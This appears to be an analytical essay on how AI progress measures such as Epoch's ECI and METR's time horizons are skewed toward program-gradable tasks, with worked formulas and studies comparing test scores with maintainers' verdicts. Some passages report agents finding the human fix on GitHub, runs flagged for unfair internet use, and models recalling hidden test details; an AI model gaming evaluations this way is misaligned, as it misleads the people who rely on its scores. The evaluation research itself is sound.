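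Whether this is a fault depends on what the index is for. Epoch compares the ECI to an IQ test and says it should capture a broad capability that is useful for many tasks, so giving less weight to a test of something separate makes sense. But if the index is supposed to represent AI progress as a whole, the method worsens the bias in the original selection, because what counts as signal depends on the majority of benchmarks, and most benchmarks have automatic graders.

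### How many benchmarks a field has

In both versions, a benchmark contributes one score per model however many questions it contains. MMLU, a general knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, contributes a single average. Ho and colleagues chose this approach because many benchmarks lack published results for individual questions. They acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty would double its total weight without adding any evidence.

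The noise term in the current method may soften this effect. If a benchmark's scores scatter only because it has a limited number of questions, each half has twice the variance of the whole, so the two halves together count about as much as the whole did. If the scores scatter because some models are particularly good at the subject, splitting the questions does not change the scatter, so each half keeps the full weight and the total doubles.

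The second case is probably common among real benchmarks, because a model that does unusually well or badly on one test of a subject tends to do the same on others. The current list has two difficulty levels of FrontierMath, two versions of ARC-AGI and two of OSWorld, a test of using a computer. Nobody split these benchmarks to gain influence, and newer versions are usually harder. But a field with six benchmarks affects the index more than a field with one, which matters because benchmark tasks are concentrated in programming.

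Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their set of benchmarks, though diverse, is probably biased towards fields such as mathematics and reasoning. They also say that benchmarks often lack realism and come nowhere near covering all economically useful tasks. They suggest that users choose their own benchmarks or give more weight to the ones they trust. This can correct the balance among existing benchmarks but can't supply missing ones.

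Trend datasets can omit benchmarks that are easy to grade. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index has almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, yet Epoch found 34 more when it built a separate index for that field. A program can often check whether an attack has worked, so these omissions must partly reflect other choices, such as which results Epoch had collected and which fields it considered general.

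Epoch's separate indices also show that a model's rank depends on the choice of benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164 on software engineering benchmarks alone. Astra scores 170 on mathematics. An index with a few more software benchmarks and a few fewer in mathematics could easily have a different leader.

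These indices can't show whether one field is improving faster than another, because Epoch takes the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and rescales the results so that every field rises at the general pace over the long run. A "hard-to-grade ECI" built this way could identify the models that do unusually well on judged work, but it would rise as fast as the general index even if progress on judged work were half as fast.

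### One ability or several

Ho and colleagues assumed a single ability because they wanted to find out whether the simplest method would give sensible results. It did fairly well, and its predictions explained an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

These figures show that one number summarises the benchmarks in the dataset reasonably well, but they provide little evidence about work outside it. If a school tested only mathematics and physics, one number per pupil might predict the marks very accurately without showing who can write.

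Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, where a model must recognise places in photographs, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. In 2025 Burnham examined this pattern with principal component analysis, which looks for the few scales that account for most of the differences between models. Ho and colleagues report that he found two. One closely resembled the ECI. The other, which he called "Claudiness", distinguished models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, as Claude models often are.

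Epoch's later figures support a milder version of this finding. In May 2026 Epoch reported that Claude models had consistently done better on software engineering and worse on mathematics than expected from their general scores, but that the mathematics gap might be closing.

Claudiness separates coding from vision and mathematics, all of which benchmarks usually grade with a program. Burnham's method could not have found a scale for skill at hard-to-grade work unless enough benchmarks tested it. The same limit applies to multidimensional versions of the index, which give each model several abilities and each benchmark a separate slope for each ability:

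μ = σ(a₁C₁ + a₂C₂ + … + a_kC_k − d)

Here *d* acts as difficulty, and *a₁* to *a_k* measure how much a benchmark depends on each ability. If *C₃* is skill at managing people and *a₃* is zero for every benchmark, *C₃* drops out of all the equations, so any value of it would fit the data equally well. Adding one management benchmark would not be enough, because the fit can't separate a skill that only one benchmark tests from that benchmark's own noise. Finding the skill would take several benchmarks whose scores rise and fall together.

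Estimating more abilities also requires more data. The 2025 model had 253 values to estimate from 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value. With four abilities, it would have roughly 900 values and fewer than two scores per value. Researchers can make up the shortfall by assuming, for instance, that each new model in a family is usually better than the last, but the results then depend partly on those assumptions.

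The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a more fundamental criticism, that an index like this measures a tendency to score well on benchmarks, which may give a distorted picture of capability. It adds that benchmarks are not independent of the models they measure. Builders often design new tests around what current models can't do. HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, both on Epoch's list, kept questions that the best models of their day got wrong. This method can reveal weaknesses only on questions that builders could already grade.

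### How METR chose its tasks

METR's time horizon has no hidden weights of this kind, because METR built its own set of tasks and measured their difficulty by human working time. The choice of tasks therefore matters even more. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), the first version of METR's paper, describes an original set of 170 tasks from three sources. METR has since enlarged the set.

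| Source | Tasks | Time a skilled person needs | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software Atomic Actions | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Single steps in programming, some of them multiple choice |
| HCAST | 97 | 1 minute to about 30 hours | Cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Machine-learning research engineering |

Programs scored all 170 tasks. Each HCAST task consists of instructions, starting materials and a scoring function that returns a number between 0 and 1. Where a task allowed partial credit, METR manually set the score that counted as success, so some human judgment entered the results, but only once per task.

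The tasks range from picking the shell script out of four files, which takes three seconds, to making a financial testing program run 30 times faster, which takes eight hours. METR wanted each task to be a separate piece of work that a person could reliably finish within a time limit. It also checked that at least one person had completed each task using only the instructions provided. These conditions exclude work that depends on knowing an organisation, such as deciding whether to fix a bug quickly or redesign the part of the program that caused it.

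METR also took account of what models were good at. Most HCAST tasks need no images, because models were better with text, and all the tasks can be done by typing commands. But METR aimed for realistic work rather than tasks that models would fail, which HellaSwag was designed to include. It also wrote the shortest tasks before seeing how any model performed on them.

METR handled duplicate tasks more carefully than the ECI, which does not group related benchmarks. METR grouped similar tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes, into families and reduced the weight of large families, so adding 20 more crosswords would not give crosswords 20 times the influence.

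Converting tasks into time raises a different difficulty, because the time depends on who does them. METR timed more than 800 human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, to estimate how long the tasks take. When it studied repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Choosing different people could therefore change a task's position on the scale, and so a model's time horizon, by a large factor.

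Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work, to test whether their tasks were too tidy. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, and the trend over time was similar for both groups. But even the messiest task had a scoring program, so the comparison covers only the tidier part of what people do at work.

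The two filters overlap because the ECI now includes METR's time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, it said METR's results were not among the inputs but might be added later. Adding them brought longer and more realistic tasks into the index, along with METR's requirement that a program can score each task.

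## How selection changes a progress curve

Program-scored tasks make up most of the ECI and all of METR's original task set. A curve built from them can still show the right pace for AI as a whole, depending on how skill changes at tasks that programs don't score. A simple model with two skills shows when the curve is wrong and by how much.

### Two skills in a plain average

Let *K* be an AI system's skill at checkable work and *H* its skill at hard-to-grade work, both in points on the same scale. All the numbers in this example are invented. This year's best system has a *K* of 100 and an *H* of 85, and both skills rise by 10 points a year.

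An index that gives *K* 90% of the weight rises from 98.5 to 108.5 next year, and one that gives *K* 30% rises from 89.5 to 99.5. The indices are 9 points apart, but both rise by 10 points a year. As long as *H* trails *K* by a constant amount, any fixed weights give the right slope.

The weights have to stay fixed. Suppose the maintainers replace some saturated components, and the share of checkable work in the index rises from 50% to 90%. *K* is 15 points ahead of *H*, so the index immediately gains 0.4 × 15 = 6 points. A curve joining the old and new versions would show seven months of progress, although no system had improved.

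Now suppose that after a few years *K* starts to rise by 20 points a year and *H* by 12. The index with 90% on *K* rises by 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 12 = 19.2 points a year, which is 1.92 times its old pace. The index with 30% on *K* rises by 14.4 points a year, or 1.44 times its old pace. Both indices use the same scores from the same systems. If checkable tasks are really 30% of the work that matters, the first index shows the pace of progress nearly doubling when it actually rose by 44%.

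The error grows with the length of the forecast. After three years at the new pace, the 90% index has risen by 57.6 points and *H* by only 36.

A short formula shows what the error depends on. Let *g* be the proportional speed-up of *K*, which is 1 here because its pace doubled. Let *τ* be the share of that speed-up that *H* also gets, which is 0.2 here because *K* gained 10 extra points a year and *H* gained 2. If *K* has weight *w* in the index, then

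speed-up of the index = 1 + *g*[*w* + (1 − *w*)*τ*]

If checkable work deserves a weight of *s* instead, the index overstates the speed-up by

error = *g*(*w* − *s*)(1 − *τ*)

In the example, this is 1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, the difference between 1.92 and 1.44. The formula assumes that both skills improved at the same pace before the change. Bad weights cause no error if hard-to-grade skill speeds up as much as easy-to-grade skill (*τ* = 1), and the most error if it doesn't speed up at all.

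### What a stitched scale hides

The ECI estimates a difficulty and a slope for every benchmark, so it reacts to a lagging skill differently than an average does. Suppose a benchmark of leadership problems depends only on *H*, with a slope of 0.1 and a 50% score at *H* = 140, so that its expected score is σ(0.1(*H* − 140)). Suppose also that the other benchmarks are all checkable, so that the index value *C* equals *K*.

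If *H* is always 15 points below *K*, the expected score becomes σ(0.1(*C* − 155)). The fit then gives the leadership benchmark a difficulty of 155. A reader would learn that leadership problems are hard, but not that AI systems are 15 points worse at leadership than at programming.

If *H* has always risen by half a point for every point of *K*, the progress curve is shallower. Let *H* = *C*/2 + 70, so that the two skills are equal at 140. The expected score is then σ(0.05(*C* − 140)), which has half the original slope, so going from 20% to 80% takes about 55 index points instead of 28. A benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard tasks can also have a shallow slope, so a shallow slope alone is not enough to identify a slow-moving skill.

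Ho and colleagues point out that multiplying every slope by some number and dividing every capability and difficulty by the same number leaves their method's predicted scores unchanged, as does adding a constant to every capability and difficulty. So the scale has no unit or zero until someone picks them, as Epoch does with its two reference models. If *H* had always moved in proportion to *K*, an index built only from leadership problems would therefore give every model the same number as an index built only from programming problems.

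Epoch AI tells users of the ECI to ignore the absolute slope and look at changes in the slope, since a steeper slope means faster progress. A constant lag or ratio between the skills does not interfere with that use, but a change in their relation does, as in the invented example when *K* speeds up from 10 to 20 points a year and *H* from 10 to 12.

The table shows the result of putting that example on a stitched scale. It uses a simplified version of the fit and assumes one new model a year for five years, with a change of pace after the third. Scores stay on the straight part of the S-curve, and the fit can adjust the slope and difficulty of the hard-to-grade benchmarks.

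| Weight on checkable benchmarks | Speed-up in a plain average | Stitched scale, hard-to-grade benchmarks run on all five models | Stitched scale, hard-to-grade benchmarks run only from the third model on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.92 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| 30% | 1.44 | 1.50 | 2.00 |

Stitching benchmarks together moves the result towards the checkable ones even when every model takes every test. The fit accounts for part of the slower progress on hard-to-grade benchmarks by giving them flatter slopes, and benchmarks with flatter slopes get less weight in the result.

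The weights make no difference in the last column. From the third model on, *H* rises by 12 points whenever *K* rises by 20, and the fit absorbs this constant ratio into the slope. The hard-to-grade benchmarks provide no information about the earlier years, when the ratio was different, so the checkable benchmarks alone determine how much the curve speeds up.

The ECI is probably closer to the last column than to the one before it. The creative-writing benchmark in the 2025 dataset came out in January 2025, and Epoch added GDPval and the Remote Labor Index later. If people run such benchmarks mostly on recent models, adding more of them will not correct the measured size of a change that happened in 2024 unless someone also runs models from 2023 on them.

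### Why checkable skill might pull ahead

Tasks that a program can grade are suitable for training as well as for benchmarks. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. Human experts would be far too slow to check the huge number of attempts this requires.

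Thomas Kwa of METR, a main author of its time-horizon paper, argues that anything a program can grade can become a training environment, and that AI companies train heavily on such environments. He concludes that gradable benchmark tasks will overestimate real-world performance at least somewhat unless they are more realistic than the companies' own training tasks, and that making them that realistic is hard.

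This could affect both the level and the pace of progress. Companies began using RLVR much more heavily around 2024, a change that can alter the relation between the skills and would raise *K* more than *H*. If they had always used it to the same extent, checkable skill might be permanently ahead, or always improving a little faster, and a stitched scale would absorb either difference.

Checkable answers are not enough for fast progress, though. Companies also have to choose to train on that kind of task, and the training has to work. A program can check many visual computer tasks, but Kwa reports that time horizons for them are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models perceive images poorly.

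Transfer is one of two things that could keep hard-to-grade skill from falling behind. If training on programming problems teaches a model to plan, notice its own mistakes and keep track of many requirements, the model may also write better legal memos. In the formula, strong transfer means a *τ* close to 1.

There is good evidence that skills rise together across models. Ho and colleagues fitted a line to about 60% of the models for which METR had published time horizons, then used it to predict the time horizons of the rest from their index values. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. But programs grade METR's tasks too, so this shows only that one kind of checkable skill predicts another.

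Researchers also disagree about how many separate skills there are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one 2023 analysis found a single general factor behind models' scores and another found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Burnham's 2025 analysis of Epoch's data found two. The blog attributes this partly to the studies sampling different populations of models. If the number of factors depends on which models are sampled, the relation between skills may well have changed over time.

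Correlation between skills across models is weak evidence of transfer. Newer models generally had more computing power, more data and more training of every kind, so their skills would improve together even if practice at one did nothing for another. Testing transfer directly would require training a model only on checkable tasks and measuring how much its hard-to-grade work improved.

Using a language model as a judge during training could also help hard-to-grade skill keep up. The judge marks each attempt against a rubric, and the mark serves as the reward. This makes some hard-to-grade work trainable, and if the judges were as good as experts, *H* could rise as fast as *K*. But the faults that judges show in benchmarks, such as favouring text they wrote themselves, would then shape what the model learns. Those faults would also raise scores on a benchmark graded by a similar judge, which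 would overstate progress on judged work much as unit tests can overstate progress on code.

Progress on hard-to-grade skills could even slow down if companies moved their limited computing power and staff towards programming and mathematics. *τ* would then be negative, and the error would be larger than if nothing had carried over.

### The acceleration of 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by fitting a line with a single bend to the scores of the best models, with the position of the bend left open. The bend fell in April 2024. Frontier capability rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, a factor of 1.95. (About one unit separates GPT-4 from GPT-5 on this scale.)

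This result is weaker than it looks. Ho and colleagues had decided to report an acceleration only when the pace at least doubled, and this one fell just short of that threshold. They also tested the procedure on artificial data in which progress never sped up. It falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% of the time depending on how noisy the data was and how long the monitoring period lasted. They therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

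Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more careful test. It compares eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and judged it mainly on how well it predicted later models up to six months ahead. It did this for the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML.

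Two straight lines fit the first three measures best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. A single line did not fit well. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so Epoch does not claim to know the exact rate.

The sudden jump probably also explains why the bend Ho and colleagues found came about five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. A continuous line with one bend can't jump, so the closest fit steepens before the jump.

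Later estimates agree on the direction and roughly on the size of the change.

| Source | Measure | Earlier pace | Later pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Original index, bend in April 2024 | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, bend in April 2024 | About 8 points a year | About 15 points a year | About 1.9 |
| Epoch AI | ECI, non-reasoning and reasoning models | 6 points a year | 14 points a year | About 2.3 |
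| Epoch AI | METR's time horizon, change in October 2024 | Not given | Not given | 1.4 |

The rows are not independent, because the first three use largely the same benchmarks and METR's time horizons now feed into the ECI. The third row's ratio is higher because it compares two kinds of model instead of two periods. For the second row, Epoch extended the data back to December 2021, but it warns that estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. An error in those estimates would change the earlier pace and therefore the ratio.

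Kwa relays a colleague's point that most of the longer tasks behind METR's time-horizon figure have estimated rather than measured human completion times. If those estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

### How much selection could explain

Selection could make the acceleration of AI as a whole look larger than it was, and the formula gives a rough idea of how much. Programs graded nearly all the benchmarks in the 2025 dataset, so *w* is close to 1, and the measured speed-up of 1.95 means *g* is about 0.95. The values of *s* and *τ* are unknown. If 30% of the work that matters is checkable and none of the gain carried over to the rest, the true speed-up was about 1.29. If half carried over, it was about 1.62, and if all of it did, it was 1.95, the same as the index.

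Selection could not easily produce the whole effect. Suppose again that 30% of the work is checkable and that progress on it sped up by 1.95 times. For the overall pace to stay the same, progress on the other 70% would have had to slow by about 40% at the same time. Companies could have neglected hard-to-grade work somewhat, but a slowdown that large would need its own evidence. Selection also can't explain why improvement sped up on the tasks that programs scored. If the scale can be trusted, that acceleration on checkable work was real.

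Epoch likewise says that the three measures where it found that progress had sped up consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which AI companies chose to improve and where a program can verify the answers. It accepts that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to verify.

WeirdML's index rose in a straight line throughout, so progress did not accelerate on every benchmark. But a program scores WeirdML too, so ease of checking does not fully explain which benchmarks accelerated. Epoch suggests that WeirdML differs because companies have not focused their recent training on its conditions, which give a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. On that account, progress on a task depends on how closely it resembles the tasks companies train on, and checkability matters because it determines which tasks they can easily train on. The evidence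 is thin, since Epoch has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times with random groups of benchmarks removed. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 for the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. This shows that no single benchmark drives the trend, but it doesn't rule out selection bias. Nearly all the benchmarks had automatic scoring, so nearly every random subset had the same bias.

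The other check was for gaming. Ho and colleagues called a benchmark "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading companies had reported a score on it, and compared scores on these benchmarks with scores on others of similar age. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks, which is two or three months of progress and could easily be chance. This is reassuring about companies practising for particular tests. But programs also graded most of the unreported benchmarks, including WeirdML and the computer game Factorio, so general training on checkable tasks could raise scores on both groups, which this comparison would not detect.

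The size of the acceleration matters because people now use such curves to judge whether AI is speeding up its own development. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in an assessment dated 5 November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, and its benchmark trend came from Anthropic's version of the ECI. That version's benchmarks are largely internal, so outsiders can't easily find out how many are scored by a program. Globaia also reports that METR admitted the public has to rely on METR's judgment far more than would be ideal.

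### Scales without a natural unit

Everything so far assumes that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale. Epoch makes this assumption explicitly, saying that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), who describes the index as measuring a tendency to score well on benchmarks, argues in *General capability* that nothing in the data supports this assumption.

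If three models released a year apart score 10, 20 and 40, the yearly gain doubles from 10 points to 20, but progress is steady when counted in doublings. Both scales rank the models in the same order. If the data can establish only that ranking, whether progress sped up depends on the choice of scale.

Time horizons show how much depends on this choice. Lewis notes that METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719 minutes. If every minute counts as the same amount of progress, the step between these two versions was larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. If every doubling counts equally instead, the step was a little more than one doubling on a fairly steady trend.

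The ECI makes this choice through its S-curve, and it assumes that the same shape fits every benchmark. When the slope is 1, going from 27% to 50% on a benchmark counts as one unit of progress, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about equally well, so the data does not clearly favour either shape. Lewis accepts that the choice affects fine details more than the overall picture, but he points out that without some such assumption the scores support only a ranking.

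Lewis's second argument is closer to gradability selection. The acceleration of 2024 coincided with the first reasoning models, but also with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where such models are strongest. If the mix of benchmarks shifted towards these fields, part of the index's acceleration would reflect the change in benchmarks. Lewis finds, as he would expect, that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. In terms of the two-skill model, the new models had a higher *K* for a given *H* than the old ones, and the new benchmarks mostly measured *K*.

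Lewis sees a similar break in METR's original tasks, between the shortest, which are single programming steps, and the longer ones, which require many steps in a row. Small improvements per step have larger effects on the longer tasks. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing ten steps in a row rises from 35% to 60%. He finds that scores began to rise faster at about the point when models finished the single steps and reached the longer tasks, so steady progress could have produced a bend there. If he is right, a shared flaw partly explains why the ECI and the time horizon agree about 2024.

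Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive. The new benchmarks could also have steeper slopes because their tasks are more alike in difficulty. WeirdML's shallow slope fits his account, but it also fits Epoch's explanation.

Epoch's two-line result does not settle the question either. The non-reasoning models that set records range from about 126 to 138 on the ECI, and the reasoning models from about 137 to 162. Because the two groups barely overlap, a scale stretched above 137 would make the reasoning models appear to improve faster even if they didn't.

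The jump is harder to dismiss than the faster pace. In December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a reasoning model, six days after Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best non-reasoning model up to then. o1 scored 142.7 and Gemini 135.2, and their margins of error did not overlap. Stretching the scale can't reverse that order, though it could change how many months of progress the gap represents. The scores also don't show whether o1 was equally far ahead at work that no program could grade.

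## Automatic scores compared with judgments of the whole task

In METR's two comparisons of tests with human reviewers, both grade the same answers, so any difference between the scores comes from the grading.

### Eighteen issues in 2025

In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they used AI tools. This seemed to conflict with METR's estimate that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, because many tasks in the trial took people about that long. METR suspected that automatic scoring made the model look more useful than it was.

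For its August 2025 comparison, METR took 18 issues (requests for a repair or a new feature) from the same trial, 15 from the code library stdlib-js and three from another library, hypothesis. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each one without seeing the tests that the human author had written. Its solutions passed all the tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 percentage points. That is roughly the rate expected from its time horizon, so the issues were not unusually hard.

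METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions in full and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

| Fault | Share of the 11 submissions that failed the tests | Share of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
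| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The agent's tests, documentation and formatting were about as poor when its code worked as when it didn't. METR estimated that the four passing submissions needed 26 minutes of repair on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken. The repair times were rough guesses by people who had not written the original code.

The "none of 15" result is weaker evidence than it seems, because 11 of the 15 submissions had already failed the tests, so the two ways of grading disagreed about only four. Even if maintainers would accept half of all submissions that pass the tests, they would still reject all four one time in 16.

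METR used one model in a simple agent, and both projects have stricter standards than most software. It also chose issues that came with many good tests, because it could not have scored the others automatically, so this sample was selected for gradability too. Issues with good tests may be more clearly defined than the rest, so the agent might do worse on ordinary issues under either kind of grading.

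### Maintainers as graders

METR's March 2026 study with maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest covered 95 issues and five models. To adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR divided every model's acceptance rate by 0.68, the rate at which they accepted human fixes, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted scores 50%. On the adjusted scale, the tests scored the models 24.2 points higher than the maintainers did, with a standard error of 2.7. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points.

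Even when METR also counted fixes that maintainers thought were more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models scored about half as well as they did on the tests. Some of the rejected fixes had poor style, while others broke other code or failed to solve the problem.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of better work. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human developer usually revises a fix after review. Better instructions might also have removed many of the style faults.

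METR also converted both sets of results into time horizons.

| Model | Fixes that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

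The issues in SWE-bench Verified vary little in length, so these estimates are less stable than METR's usual ones. The maintainers' column is especially noisy, but it shows that the choice of grader can change the models' ranking. GPT-5 ranks second on the tests but is tied for last according to the maintainers, who found its code quality much worse than that of the Claude models.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's time horizons are almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, partly because programs score all the tasks. The maintainers' verdicts support a milder criticism. An employer who relied on the 50-minute figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would be badly misled, but the automatic grader and the maintainers both ranked that model first.

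### Whether the difference has narrowed

METR's researchers accepted none of the four passing submissions in 2025, and the maintainers accepted about half in 2026. The later study used much easier tasks, so the higher acceptance rate doesn't show that the gap between automatic scores and human judgment closed. The human-written fixes in the later study changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier one.

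In the 2026 study, the gap grew by 9.6 points a year (standard error 5.5), which METR considers weak evidence. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the growth fell to 4.1 points a year (standard error 12.1). The gap widened by more than 20 points a year on Sphinx and pytest but narrowed by 12 on scikit-learn. In time horizons, the confidence interval for the difference in doubling time ran from −158 to 2 months, which METR finds "hard to take seriously".

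Even the 9.6 points may not mean that mergeable work improved more slowly in proportion to where it started. METR's adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that the models averaged about 58% on the tests and 33% with the maintainers, and that the test score rose by about 28 points a year and the adjusted acceptance rate by about 18. If the maintainers had always accepted the same proportion of passing fixes, the gap would have widened by about 12 points a year, slightly more than METR measured.

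Entropic Thoughts' *Are LLMs not getting better?* examines whether the acceptance rates alone show any improvement, but five models are too few to tell. Acceptance rose a lot between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then hardly at all with Claude Opus 4, although poor style was the worst problem in more of the rejected fixes.

No one appears to have repeated the comparison with models released in 2026. *Notes*, which lists METR's shorter studies up to mid-November, includes no later study with maintainers.

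The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes its 150 tasks. Open-source maintainers wrote them, spending more than 40 hours on each, and specified what they would require before merging a fix. Tests check whether the code works, programs check its formatting and the size of the change, and a language model reviews its quality. A fix that fails any essential requirement scores zero. In June 2026 the highest-scoring model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

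One task is to write a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings longer than one line, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest directly. Users would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The maintainer had made it an essential requirement that the whole warning go through the function.

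So 2026 models still write working code that maintainers would reject, but FrontierCode can't show whether they do so less often than 2025 models did. Its tasks are different, Cognition picked them to be difficult, and the main score is a weighted total instead of the share of fixes a maintainer would accept. Cognition also sells a product in this market. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs flagged for unfair internet use. METR had a similar problem in 2025 and had to exclude runs in which the agent found the human fix on GitHub.

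The productivity trial can't settle the question either. METR began a new one in August 2025 with newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) calls its data an unreliable signal. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small.

### Tests that are wrong in both directions

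Maintainers reject some fixes that pass the tests for reasons that no test could easily cover, such as confusing code, and others because they are wrong in ways that careless tests missed. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured the second problem in *SWE-ABS*. They wrote extra tests for code that the original tests never ran, and then wrote plausible but wrong fixes to find out what the tests still missed. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the top 30 agents' fixes that had previously passed SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent fell from 78.80% to 62.20% and dropped to fifth place.

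Other researchers found that a smaller share of passing fixes were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites one check that found 12.75% and another that found 7.8%. It is hard to infer a trend from these figures, because the share also depends on how hard each team looked for errors and which agents it examined.

Tests can also reject correct work, which makes an automatic score too low. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

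In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, one set of tests imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the problem description did not mention. One change to the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

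The 59.4% applies only to problems that o3 often failed, and amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. If the rest were sound, a programmer who solved all of them would score about 84%. The record at the time was 80.9%, so part of the recent slowdown in scores could come from flaws in the benchmark.

METR's maintainers reviewed fixes that had failed the tests on 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding, because METR did not choose those fixes at random and asked whether a maintainer would merge them. A fix could solve the problem, fail an unfair test and still be too untidy to merge. OpenAI would call this a fault in the test, but METR would not.

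Memorization can hide these faults. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. In one problem, the tests required a setting that the problem description did not mention, and the model's reasoning showed that it had recalled the setting from the software's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or details of the problem descriptions. Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" but still counts it towards the ECI.

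OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in July after a similar audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Investigators using AI agents judged 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks broken (27.4%), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that passed incomplete work. The best models' score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and if so, at least 10 points of the final score came from broken tasks.

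A simple formula shows how such errors distort progress. Let *p* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *a* the share of wrong solutions that the tests accept, and *r* the share of correct solutions that they reject. Then

automatic score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + (1 − *a* − *r*)*p*

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports estimates of both error rates for SWE-Bench Pro. The company Datacurve ran ten model configurations on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each solution worked. The tests accepted 8.5% of the wrong solutions and rejected 24% of the correct ones. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, DeepSWE, which had much lower rates of both errors.

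With these rates, a model that really solves 20% of the tasks would get an automatic score of 22%, and one that solves 80% would get 62.5%. A real gain of 60 points would be measured as about 40, so the measured pace of progress would be about a third too slow.

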